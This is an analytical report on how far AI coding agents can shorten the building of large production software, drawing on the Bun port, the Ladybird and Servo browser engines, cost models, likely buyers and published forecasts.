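Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Among the agent users, students who had done poorly on a coding quiz built games as accurate as those of students who had done well. But the stronger students understood their code better, and agent users as a group understood theirs much less than chatbot users did. This suggests that agents can make up for a lack of skill in building something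 small, but not in understanding it. However, the experiment used an old model, GPT-4.1, the task took less than an hour, and even the "experts" were students.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) analysed 6,819 agent-written changes in real projects. Compared with occasional contributors, a project's core developers suggested more alternatives during review and did more to keep the code maintainable. They also had more success in getting changes accepted, though they may have more influence over what their projects accept.

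He and colleagues found no significant difference in how much AI increased the output of junior and senior engineers. They counted changes without measuring their quality, so their result is consistent with Balepur's. Expertise seems to matter more for knowing whether to trust code than for producing it.

### Could a shortage of experts delay a project?

Of the four jobs, taking responsibility looks the most permanent, because it depends more on laws and customers than on what models can do. In design, agents can already reproduce an established architecture, but people still decide what a product is for and which compromises to accept. Agents can also write most of the tests, but someone who knows the users has to decide what counts as success.

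Of the work experts still do, reviewing code line by line is shrinking fastest. In July 2025, MIT's *Can AI really code?* listed large codebases and superficial tests among the main obstacles for AI. Within a year, agents had ported Bun, though they had a test suite that people had built over years.

Even a company that insisted on reading every line of code could probably manage it. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a million lines would take 5,000 hours, or 2.5 person-years, so ten reviewers doing nothing else would need three months. If agents rewrote every line twice before release, the reviewers would need nine months to read all three versions. That would seriously delay a project whose code takes weeks to write.

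The number of experts needed also seems small. One person led the Bun port, three started StrongDM's team, and OpenAI's internal product had between three and seven engineers. A production browser would need specialists in several fields, including security and graphics, but perhaps dozens of people rather than hundreds. A start-up might spend many months recruiting them, but companies that make browsers or similar software already employ such people. Only one project has to succeed for the forecast to come true.

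A shortage of experts could become more serious in the 2030s if new programmers rely on agents and never learn to understand large systems. For a project that starts in 2027 or 2028, a more likely problem is that the right experts exist but their employers have assigned them to other work.

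## Why would the project take a year or more if the code takes days?

Even with the right experts in place, a team with working code does not yet have software people can depend on. Agents ported Bun in eleven days, but the stable release came fourteen weeks after the merge. Much of what remains involves waiting for other people, including users, website owners, security researchers and regulators. Whether a large project still takes a year depends mostly on how far agents can shorten those waits.

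### From working code to dependable software

A team usually finds out what users need by letting them try a prototype. Agents can build one in days, so the team can test several ideas instead of one. But the team still has to recruit testers and watch them until the novelty wears off, which probably takes a few weeks for each round of testing.

The software must also work with everything around it. Ladybird's developers had spent a year on test suites and benchmarks before they made real websites their main priority in January 2026. Some of those sites rely on behavior that no standard defines. For example, no rule specifies how many keystrokes one "undo" should reverse, so the developers ran a large editing test in other browsers, recorded the results and made Ladybird match them. Agents are well suited to this work because an existing browser shows the correct behavior.

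Other compatibility problems start with the websites. The New York Times and CNN sent broken pages to any browser that identified itself as Ladybird, so since August Ladybird has hidden its name from both. The 3D map streets.gl was blank in Ladybird for two years before the developers fixed it in July. Agents can repair such faults quickly, but somebody has to find them first, and many are behind logins or payment pages. The number of undiscovered faults therefore sets the minimum length of this stage.

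Agents can speed up security testing too. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla uses leading AI models to find and fix security bugs in Firefox. But security testing has no clear end point, because finding no more flaws does not prove that none are left. A careful company also wants outside testers, whose schedules it does not control.

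Fast coding can even make security testing take longer. Almost every demonstrated attack on Ladybird used the same kind of JavaScript object to reach the rest of the program's memory. The developers confined those objects to a reserved region in July and extended the protection in August. In September, according to Ladybird, they worked on security with the specialist company Trail of Bits. In October they added a compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code as it runs, and replaced the engine for WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser. Attackers have often found flaws in such components in other browsers. Ladybird's new compiler and engine were less than two months old when the alpha came out, so outsiders had little time to attack them.

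The company then releases the software in stages, first to a small group and then to larger ones. Agents can read crash reports and write fixes overnight, but users still have to install the fixes. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, yet Mozilla still keeps the details of fixed security bugs private until most users have updated. Business customers may not want faster updates, and a bank that takes a month to approve an update will not necessarily go faster because its supplier does. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that faster patching could itself cause problems if firms cannot adapt their testing and recovery processes safely.

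Most software needs no certificate, but some platforms and buyers require one. Apple has to approve a browser engine before it can run on iPhones in the European Union, and regulators approve software for aircraft and many medical devices. Agents can prepare the evidence and paperwork, but how long approval takes after that depends on the reviewer.

Fixing the faults that appear in real use is the hardest stage to shorten without a large audience. To be 95% confident that serious faults occur less than once in every million hours of use, a company needs about three million hours without one. A thousand testers who each use the program for two hours a day would take about four years to reach that total, while a million users would take a day and a half. This favours companies that already have a large audience, although few would give a barely tested browser to a million people at once. Some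 faults appear only on certain dates, such as when a certificate expires, but engineers can look for many of these by setting the clock forward.

### What a partial speed-up saves

If coding is only part of a project, making it faster can save only that part of the time. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. For a project planned to take 24 months:

new length = 24 × ((1 − c) + c / s)

Here c is the share of the project's time that coding takes, and s is how many times faster agents make coding. If coding takes 40% of a 24-month project (c = 0.4) and becomes 20 times faster (s = 20), its 9.6 months shrink to about half a month. The other 14.4 months remain, so the project still takes about 15 months.

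| Coding's share of the original plan | Length if coding is 20 times faster | Length if everything else also takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 20.2 months | 10.2 months |
| 20% | 19.4 months | 9.8 months |
| 40% | 14.9 months | 7.7 months |
| 60% | 10.3 months | 5.5 months |
| 80% | 5.8 months | 3.4 months |

The share of one sixth comes from Fred Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he suggested allowing a third of the schedule for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing the parts and a quarter for testing the whole. Agents now test parts as they write them, and coding and testing the parts together make up 42% of Brooks's schedule, close to the 40% in the example.

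The exact coding speed-up has little effect on the project's total length. Kling (2026) needed about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts to port parts of Ladybird's JavaScript engine, which he thought would have taken him "multiple months" by hand. That suggests a speed-up of perhaps four to ten times, while Sumner's estimate for Bun implies more than thirty. If coding is 40% of the plan, a tenfold speed-up shortens the project to 15.4 months, and even instant coding would leave 14.4 months of other work.

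The result is far more sensitive to the speed of the other stages. If they went 25% faster, the whole project would take about a year. If 24 months was the right starting length, the prediction that such projects need more than a year therefore holds only if agents barely speed up anything except coding. A project planned for 48 months would still take about 30 months with coding 20 times faster.

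The formula also assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. Teams often overlap them, for example by testing early versions with users while engineers write the rest. Where coding already overlaps with a slower stage, speeding up the coding saves even less time than the table shows.

### Does Brooks's law apply to agents?

A company that falls behind might try to catch up by adding workers. Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a warning now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, and the people who train them have to stop their own work. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Some tasks also cannot be divided.

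Training is much less of a problem for agents. A new copy of a model can read the project's rules in minutes without interrupting anyone. This works only if people have written the rules down, but Lopopolo's team had to do that anyway.

Communication is still a problem, but a harness can limit it. FastRender had 2,000 agents, which makes almost two million possible pairs, but its workers reported only to their planners. Lin told Willison that most commits caused no conflicts, because the planners divided the work to avoid overlap. He also split the browser into separate streams of work, each with its own harness on its own machine. His earlier designs had wasted most of their extra agents, but that is still a milder problem than the one Brooks's law describes, in which extra workers make things worse.

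The full law applies more closely to agents when they share something that any of them can damage, as they did early in the Bun port. But Sumner could change the agents' instructions and restart them, which a manager can't do with a department of new employees.

Adding agents, like adding people, speeds up a task only if someone can find a way to divide it. Otherwise, the extra agents only add cost. Carlini's sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug until he found a way to give each one a different bug to work on.

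Ladybird is close to a direct test of the law. In June 2026 Kling restricted code contributions to maintainers, because AI had made it too easy for strangers to submit changes that look like serious work. Commits still rose steeply from July and peaked in late October, according to a chart that Willison reproduced. The project had already missed its original summer target for the alpha when its developers set agents to work on the Web Platform Tests. Ladybird reports that the browser gained 108 passes in July, when the developers were working mainly on other things, and 75,650 in October.

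This is good evidence that a team can add agents late in a project without slowing down, at least for work that divides into thousands of small fixes. It is weaker evidence about the release date, because the alpha did not depend on a higher test score.

### How long browser engines have taken

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For new browser engines that class is small, because most new browsers reuse the engine from Chrome, Firefox or Safari. Ladybird and Servo are the two best-known recent projects to develop a new engine instead.

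| | Ladybird | Servo |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2019, as part of the SerenityOS operating system; separate since 2022 | 2012, as a research project at Mozilla |
| Team | Seven paid engineers in May 2025, plus volunteers until June 2026 | Mozilla staff until 2020, then other companies and volunteers |
| Latest milestone | First alpha, 23 November 2026 | Version 0.8.0, November 2026 |
| Use of agents | Heavy in 2026 | Its rules banned AI-generated code in 2025 |

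Servo's fourteen years are a poor guide to how long the work must take, because Mozilla laid off most of the team in 2020 and the engine is meant for use inside other applications, not mainly as a browser for the public. But its history does show how long basic features can take to arrive. Major browsers have supported CSS Grid, a common method of page layout, since 2017. Servo turned it on by default only in August 2026, and Servo (2026) reported that many websites looked much better as a result. The project's monthly commits rose from 417 that August to a record 588 in October, according to Servo (2026).

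Ladybird is a better guide because it has had full-time engineers and a plan to reach the public. Slashdot's *SerenityOS Creator Is Building an Independent, Standards-First Browser Called 'Ladybird'* is the source for the team size in the table and for the target of a first alpha in summer 2026. If summer ended on 31 August, the alpha was twelve weeks late. According to a forum post, *I built and briefly tested a pre-alpha version of Ladybird*, the roadmap then has a beta in 2027 and a stable release in 2028, which would be about six years after Ladybird became a separate project.

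The alpha was late even though agents had made coding much faster. Other work may have held it up. At the end of August the developers wrote that most of the remaining work was on things outside the engine, such as crash reports, signed installers and automatic updates. But those are ordinary programming tasks, and agents could have written much of the code in days.

A better explanation may be that the developers used the extra speed to build more. During 2026 they moved large parts of the engine to Rust, created a small programming language for their JavaScript interpreter and redesigned the user interface. They had previously decided against compiling JavaScript to machine code, but did so in October. A company with competitors could easily do the same, since a rival's better browser is a reason to add features before release. It would then use agents to release a better product at the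 end of the year instead of releasing sooner.

The test scores also make progress look faster than it was, because the test suite keeps growing. Ladybird passed 1,964,649 tests in October 2025 and about 220,000 more a year later. In October 2025 alone, the suite gained 100,751 tests, which accounted for most of that month's increase in passes.

### How often large projects overrun

Two engines are too few to estimate how late a third might be. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, compared the planned and actual results of 1,471 IT projects. The average project cost 27% more than planned. One in six did far worse, with cost overruns averaging 200% and schedule overruns averaging almost 70%.

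If the 15-month project in the earlier example ran 70% over schedule, it would take about 25 months, which would cancel out all the time the agents had saved.

The figures apply only partly to software built by agents. Most of the projects were in US public agencies, which often replace systems that thousands of employees already use, and people wrote all the code. A new browser does not have to take over decades of records from an old system. Agents also shorten the delay when a team chooses the wrong design, because they can rewrite the code in days. But they don't prevent a customer from changing its mind or a supplier from delivering late.

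Projects that use agents still miss their dates. Ladybird's delay was under a fifth of the time between the May 2025 target and the end of August 2026. Sumner first planned to release the new Bun 54 days after merging it but took 98, an overrun of 81%, although added features may explain some of that. Both delays came when agents could already write code quickly, so people still seem to underestimate the rest of the work.

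### The case for a much shorter plan

A year-long plan may be mostly a habit of human teams. Companies plan carefully before coding because rewriting code used to take months. They schedule long test periods because people test slowly and take days to fix the bugs they find. If a rewrite takes a week, a team can skip much of the planning, build something, see what fails and build it again.

Ladybird's work on its style engine, the component that decides how each part of a page should look, supports this view. The developers replaced most of the engine in August. To check the new version, they recorded real browsing sessions containing millions of events, replayed them, and treated any difference in the output as a failure. The browser's score on StyleBench, a speed test for this kind of work, rose from about 3.5 to about 83 that month. The developers used a similar method to move the code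 that reads CSS, the language of page styling, from C++ to Rust. They ran both versions on the full test suite and deleted the old one only when the results no longer differed. Methods like these shorten testing as well as coding.

However, replaying a recorded session only tests what users did in the past. It cannot show what a new group of users will do, or how an attacker will respond to a browser worth attacking. The argument for a shorter plan is stronger for software that replaces something familiar than for new software that people don't yet trust.

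Convincing evidence would be a major new system that reaches a stable release within a year of its first commit, handles passwords or payments, and then runs for six months with no more serious faults than its established rivals. OpenAI's advertising product might qualify if the company published its size, start date and faults. A stable version of Kitesurf by its first anniversary in May 2027 would be a partial success, because its makers reused existing components. A stable release of the Ladybird browser in 2027, a year ahead of its roadmap, would suggest that agents are shortening the later stages too. If Ladybird passes nearly every test next year but becomes stable only in late 2028, those stages probably do determine how long the project takes.

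### When a better model arrives halfway

During a year-long project, a newer model will probably supersede the one the team started with. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, counts three significant jumps in the abilities of models and coding agents in the year to November 2026. At that rate, there would be about four during a 15-month project. A team might reasonably wonder whether to wait for the next jump.

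Suppose agents double in speed every d months, and a coding job would take W months at today's speed. A team that waits w months finishes after:

w + W × 2^(−w/d)

Waiting for faster agents brings the finish forward only if the coding would take more than about 1.44 times as long, at the current speed, as that speed takes to double. If speed doubled every six months, the coding would have to take almost nine months at the current speed. Agents now write large programs in weeks, so it makes no sense to delay the start just to get faster coding.

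Waiting makes more sense when current models cannot do the work at all. For example, Opus 4.5 could not write a compiler good enough for large real programs, but Opus 4.6 could. A company that spent the months before Opus 4.6 trying to fix the older model's compiler might have wasted most of that time. Collecting tests and studying what users needed would have been a better use of it, because that work would not have gone out of date when the new model arrived.

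Restarting also takes less work than it used to, as the Bun port showed, and a good test suite can carry over to the new version. But a restart discards the old code's track record with real users. Before release, that loss is small. Once a million people have used a browser for six months, a restart would force its developers to earn back some of those users' trust, so they would probably replace one component at a time, as Ladybird's developers do.

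## Who would pay for such a project?

A company with the right experts and a year to spare still needs a reason to begin. It can keep its old software, buy someone else's or extend a free program. A new large system has to beat the best of these options by enough to cover its own cost:

p × V > M + E + L + S

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, and V is the revenue or savings it would bring beyond those of the best alternative. M, E, L and S are the costs of models, experts, launch and long-term support. The condition can fail even if agents write perfect code for free, because reducing M to zero does not raise V.

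### What models cost compared with people

The table compares the reported costs of using models with the cost of the human labour the models might replace. It assumes an engineer costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, or $100 an hour.

| Work | Model cost | Human effort | Cost of that effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Just under $20,000 | No estimate | — |
| Port of Bun | About $165,000 | 3 person-years | $600,000 |
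| Rebuilding gotree, a MirrorCode task | $251 | 2 to 17 weeks | $8,000 to $68,000 |
| One run on a large MirrorCode program | $2,600 | Probably months | — (no agent rebuilt the largest programs) |

Models were about 3.6 times cheaper than people for Bun and between 32 and 270 times cheaper for gotree. Carlini gives no figure for what the compiler would have cost if people had written it, but writes that he could not have produced it himself for anything close to $20,000.

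Most of the money goes on reasoning, reviews and work that the agents later redo, rather than on writing the final code. Sumner reports that Bun's agents generated 690 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. That is nearly 700 tokens for each line of the million-line change, though a line of code needs perhaps ten. The compiler's agents generated about 1,400 per line. A buyer who wants more checking should therefore expect a larger bill.

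An outside buyer would also pay more than Anthropic did. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely points out that Anthropic sells tokens at a profit, so the port cost the company less than the $165,000 list price. He compares that price to a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company.

The port's value lies in results such as the 128 old bugs that the Rust version had fixed by July, but nobody has estimated what those results are worth in dollars. The difference between $600,000 and $165,000 shouldn't be counted as savings, because Bun's team would never have done the port by hand.

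### The rest of the bill

Writing the code is a small part of a product's cost if a company must support the product for years. The invented figures below illustrate how the parts might compare for a modest commercial system.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Models during development | Six times Bun's bill | $1 million |
| Experts | Ten people for 15 months | $2.5 million |
| Launch | Outside security tests, documentation, marketing | $2 million |
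| Support | Eight people for five years | $8 million |
| Total | | $13.5 million |

Five years is a realistic period for support. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers to fix security flaws for at least that long.

Models make up 7% of this total. If the project has a 50% chance of success, V must exceed $27 million. Free models would lower that threshold only to $25 million, while raising the chance of success to 75% would lower it to $18 million. A company should therefore be willing to spend heavily on models, tests and experts if they make failure less likely.

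The formula is a little too strict because a company that gives up never pays for support. Counting support only when the project succeeds lowers the required value from $27 million to $19 million.

Models could still become a large expense after release. McCarthy suggested a rate of about $20,000 a month per engineer for StrongDM's method. At that rate, the eight-person support team would spend $9.6 million on models over five years, more than the team's salaries. The team might also get much more done, or a smaller team might be enough.

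Cheap code helps most by letting a company find out early whether to continue. Suppose a system would be worth $40 million but has only a 20% chance of success. Its expected value is $8 million, so no sensible company would commit $13.5 million to it. But if a $500,000 trial could reveal whether it would succeed, the company would spend the other money only in the good case:

0.2 × ($40 million − $13.5 million) − $0.5 million = $4.8 million

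The project is now worth trying. Sumner did something similar when he set aside a week to test a new model on Bun. Real trials are less informative than this one because a prototype can show that agents can write the code but gives little evidence of whether customers will buy it.

### Why a browser is a hard sell

Suppose search companies pay a browser maker $3 a year for each user. A million users would bring in $15 million over five years. If the project had an even chance of success, the maker would need 1.8 million users for its expected revenue to cover the $13.5 million in the example. Eight people would also be a very small team to keep a browser secure.

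Finding those users would be difficult. Goldman quotes Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, who said of FastRender that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". FastRender was unfinished, but even a finished engine would mostly show people pages they can already see.

The bigger problem is that the company could earn the same $15 million by building its browser on Chromium, which is free. V therefore includes only what a new engine adds, which is close to nothing for most browsers. Ladybird's donors may place a high value on independence from Google, but it is hard to sell to customers.

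Kitesurf is an exception because running many copies of Chromium costs money. Even allowing for its slower speed, Kitesurf used only about 36% as much memory as Chromium for the same screenshots. A company that spent $10 million a year on memory for such tasks would save up to $6.4 million a year, or $32 million over five years. That saving would justify the example project even at a 50% chance of success. The saving would be smaller if Kitesurf needed more processor time, or if many tasks still required Chromium.

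A browser is therefore one of the less likely major new commercial systems for agents to build, unless its users are other programs.

### AI companies building for themselves

AI companies have the easiest condition to meet. They pay less for their own models, and some of their engineers can use new ones before release. Willison notes that Anthropic's staff do not pay for their tokens. These companies also have customers waiting. At its August rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI's advertising business would cover the cost of the example project in about five days.

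AI companies' projects also advertise their models. According to Goldman, a post by Cursor's chief executive about FastRender received more than 6 million views. But a demonstration gets most of that attention in its first week, while supporting a product costs money for years. An AI company can therefore get much of the publicity without finishing the product, which may be one reason so many of the projects from early 2026 ended as experiments.

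Some companies have gone further with software they need. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub ported the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to Rust, producing about 800,000 lines of production code. That is larger than the Rust version of Bun was in July, but it is also a port. AI companies rarely announce budgets or release dates for new products, so outsiders may learn of a qualifying project only after it is in use, as they did with OpenAI's advertising software.

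### Owners of ageing systems

Companies with old software have the most money at stake. PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026) reports that banks spend up to 85% of their IT budgets on keeping decades-old systems running. For a bank with a $1 billion IT budget, that could be $850 million a year. A replacement that cut this by a tenth would save $425 million over five years, enough to justify a project with a 50% chance of success that was ten times as expensive as the example.

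Cisco, which makes networking equipment, has announced the most ambitious plan. Royle (2026) reports in *Cisco chief found a 27-year-old ex-founder* that the company aims to rewrite 98% of its legacy code within 24 months, or by about October 2028. Its president, Jeetu Patel, gave the job to Padmanabhan Krishnamurthy, a former start-up founder who thought a two-person team could do it. Krishnamurthy has unlimited tokens and allowed himself four weeks to prove the idea.

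Two engineers for two years would cost $800,000 under the earlier assumption, so Cisco is risking little at first. But Gergely lists three requirements for repeating Bun's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing the outcome. Cisco meets the last one. Krishnamurthy joined Cisco only in 2025, so he will probably need help from people who know the old code. Patel admits that mixing newcomers with veterans can cause friction.

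Old systems often lack the tests as well. Dan Wallach manages Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR), a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. In his talk *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) says that about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems exploit memory flaws in C or C++ programs. Rust would prevent most such flaws. Translating the code is difficult, but Wallach thinks it is even harder to prove the new version equivalent when the old code is its only specification. TRACTOR also has to convince a team to abandon code that already works.

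DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* (TRACTOR) programme aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's code. It began in June 2025 with six teams, one of which, a group of four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). In early 2026 Wallach had tested the teams only on small programs written for the purpose, and he thought it too early to name winners. TRACTOR pays for tools, so somebody else would have to pay for a production system.

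Wallach also cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Bun's port cost 31 cents in model usage per line of Zig, and Sumner's estimate implies that porting it by hand would have cost only about $1.12 a line. Either the industry estimate includes a lot of testing, certification and installation, or it is far too high. If it is roughly right for critical systems, translation is a small part of the cost, and agents will save these owners much less than Bun's figures suggest.

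Microsoft's plans are less definite than a senior engineer there first suggested. Galen Hunt wrote in December 2025 that his goal was to eliminate every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030, but he soon clarified that his team was doing research and that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust.

Smaller projects show how an owner can make up for missing tests. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes moving 40,000 lines of Fortran to C++ for a European energy company. The program simulates underground reservoirs and had no test suite or central documentation. Mistral's engineers first built a system to compare the numerical results of the old and new versions, and had agents document the old code before translating it. PYMNTS reports that Brazil's largest bank checked every business rule that AI extracted from its old programs and cut the time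 for moving some mainframe systems by up to 70%.

Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* acknowledges that agents may finish such work in months, but that the owner's process for approving changes still determines how fast the project moves. This admission is fairly persuasive because Anthropic sells the agents and has an incentive to promise speed.

This group may well produce the first very large agent-written systems in banks or networks. Most would be ports, which would not count as new under the forecast's definition. A redesigned system could count, but its owner could no longer use the old program as a guide to correct behaviour.

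### Start-ups copying business software

A start-up can target software that customers already pay a lot for. Suppose it copies a product that costs a large company $2 million a year and charges $1 million a year instead. Each customer would bring in $5 million over five years, so six would be enough to meet the condition at even odds.

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can make such copies. Eight models each tried three times to build simplified versions of 12 products, including Shopify, Notion and Zendesk, starting with a written specification and no code. The researchers checked the finished programs with hidden tests and with another agent that used the programs through a browser. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 74%.

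The failures were often in the functions that customers pay for. Across all the models, copies of the shop software Shopify passed 72% of tests on basic features but only 8% on simultaneous checkouts. In 22 of 24 attempts, two shoppers could both buy the last item in stock. Copies of Calendly, which schedules meetings, let two people book the same slot in 16 of 24 attempts, and many offered times that do not exist on the day the clocks go forward.

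Chauhan and colleagues show that a cheap copy can look finished well before it is safe to sell. But the agents in these tests worked alone, and stronger models had appeared by December. An expert would also know to test for double bookings, and an agent could probably fix most of them once somebody pointed them out.

A start-up that solved this would also face competition, because its rivals could copy an expensive product cheaply too, and the original seller could cut its price. The customer's current bill therefore overstates V. Customers would also need to move years of records and connections to other software. No start-up seems to have announced a major copy of this kind with both a budget and a release date, so this group is harder to include in a forecast than Cisco or Cloudflare.

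### What could stop a buyer

A failed product can cost its maker more than the money spent building it. If the Shopify copy oversells stock, a shop using it has to refund customers and may demand compensation from the maker. In 18 of 24 attempts at copying the design tool Figma, users could open other people's private workspaces. A company selling a product with that flaw could face claims far larger than what it paid to use the AI model.

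Disclaimers will also protect sellers less in some markets. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It holds makers liable when a defective product injures people or damages their property or personal data, even if the maker was not negligent. The directive does not cover most losses between businesses, so it matters more to a browser maker than to a company selling payroll software. Cisco can also reduce its risk by keeping its old code available while customers try the new version.

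The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of what a model produces. A company might therefore have weak copyright over code that agents wrote, although it may own parts that people wrote or substantially changed. This matters less for software that runs on the company's own servers, because rivals don't see the code.

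The other problem is that the new code might copy someone else's. Companies traditionally avoid this with a "clean room", in which one group describes what a program does and a second group, which has never seen the program's code, writes a new version. Carlini called his compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access, but Claude could still reproduce code it memorised in training. Epoch AI raises the same concern about MirrorCode. Owners who translate their own code mostly avoid this problem, but a start-up that copies an open-source product might have to check its code for similarities and comply with the original licence.

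Financing became tighter in the autumn of 2026. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) linked the sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November to worries about financing and returns on AI spending. Start-ups are the most exposed, because they need investors to pay for years of support before they have enough customers. A $13.5 million project is small for Cisco or a bank, and falling profits could make such a company keener to cut the cost of its old systems. A longer downturn might affect everyone by pushing AI companies to raise their prices. If model prices tripled, the example project would cost $15.5 million, assuming the support team made little use of models. At StrongDM's rate of use, it would cost over $40 million.

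A buyer could also lose access to the model altogether. Gergely reports that US export controls made Claude Fable, the model Sumner had used, unavailable for a time, and that it was available again worldwide by July 2026. An interruption of a few weeks could ruin an eleven-day project but would matter much less to a two-year one, provided the team could switch models. The team could still use its code and tests, but it would have to adjust its harness to the new model, and a weaker model might not be able to do the hardest parts. A careful buyer would test a second supplier's model in advance, or keep a copy of a model whose weights are public.

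### The case for many small programs

Cheap code could also reduce demand for large systems. Companies use the same large products partly because they could not each afford to write their own. Most customers use only some of a product's features, so if agents can build those in a week, a company may prefer a small program that fits its needs.

Engineer's Codex similarly argues that engineers used to share code wherever possible because maintaining two versions was expensive. Shopify is now rewriting its mobile apps, replacing one shared code base with separate ones for iPhones and Android phones. If other companies do the same, total spending on agent-written software could grow quickly without producing many major systems.

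Support costs limit how far this can go. The $13.5 million in the example comes to $135,000 for each of 100 customers. A company that built its own small version would spend $250,000 on a quarter of one engineer's time over the same five years, before paying for any models. Small programs cost less when they need almost no support, or when agents can provide it. They are also a poor fit for work that many people must do on the same records. A bank's branches cannot each keep their own version of a customer's balance, and a store needs one shared system so that it doesn't sell the last item in stock twice.

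## What dates have forecasters given, and how have they fared?

Hardly anyone has published a date for when AI agents will build major production software. Willison's prediction about browsers comes closest, but he gave no probability. Prediction markets and expert surveys have focused on test scores, AI revenue and the arrival of human-level AI. It is hard to find a public forecasting question, with rules for settling it, about an agent-built browser, operating system or commercial product.

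Other forecasters have predicted when AI will reach related milestones, such as agents completing tasks of a given length or AI writing a given share of code. Those forecasts could come true without anyone building a major product, so their exact wording matters.

### Cotra's forecast and her revision

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than 15 hours and more than about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she chose a higher figure because growth might have sped up.

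Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. Her test was whether the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and see its progress slow by less than a quarter.

She revised the first forecast within weeks, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In her second post on Planned Obsolescence, she expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. She kept her 10% estimate, which other forecasters had told her was too high.

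The horizon of about 40 hours reported in November suggests that Cotra's first forecast was too low and her second too high. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in mid-November would grow to a little over 50 by the end of December, about twice her first figure and half her second. At this pace, each forecast was off by only about four months.

Cotra's reasoning about larger projects may be more useful than either number. Several people can't share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. They could divide an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, but the parts would keep affecting each other. A month's work is fairly easy to divide, and she suspects that most projects lasting many person-months are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project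 of any size, with some agents managing the others.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People do better work when they understand the whole project, and task lists don't capture all of that understanding. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

Two months is roughly 350 working hours, or about three doublings from 40 hours. At the November rate, agents would have a 50% chance of doing that planning themselves in about October 2027. Cotra gave the two months only as an illustration, and the quality of a plan is hard to score, so the real date could be much later. But a project with expert oversight doesn't have to wait until agents can plan, because people can divide the work, as Sumner did for Bun.

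### Ninety per cent of which code?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, though programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

The forecast was too early even on the most generous reading, which covers only Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the prediction, estimated that AI was writing around half of the lines the company merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Including throwaway scripts would have brought the company's total closer to 90%, but few people would have understood the prediction that way.

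The company's own figures later rose, though not consistently. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) gives a lower figure for May, "more than 80%" of merged code. Anthropic may have passed 90% since then, but by May the original six-month deadline had already passed eight months earlier.

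Elsewhere, the reported share of AI-written code was lower. In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Respondents to a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure of 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but these figures make 90% look unlikely.

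Counting lines also exaggerates the change in how people work. A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines, but that much of this code was for programs nobody would otherwise have written. Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but does not show how much the output of useful software has grown. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which tracks Amodei's prediction, links to an October news report on a study in which the need for human review absorbed the gains from faster coding.

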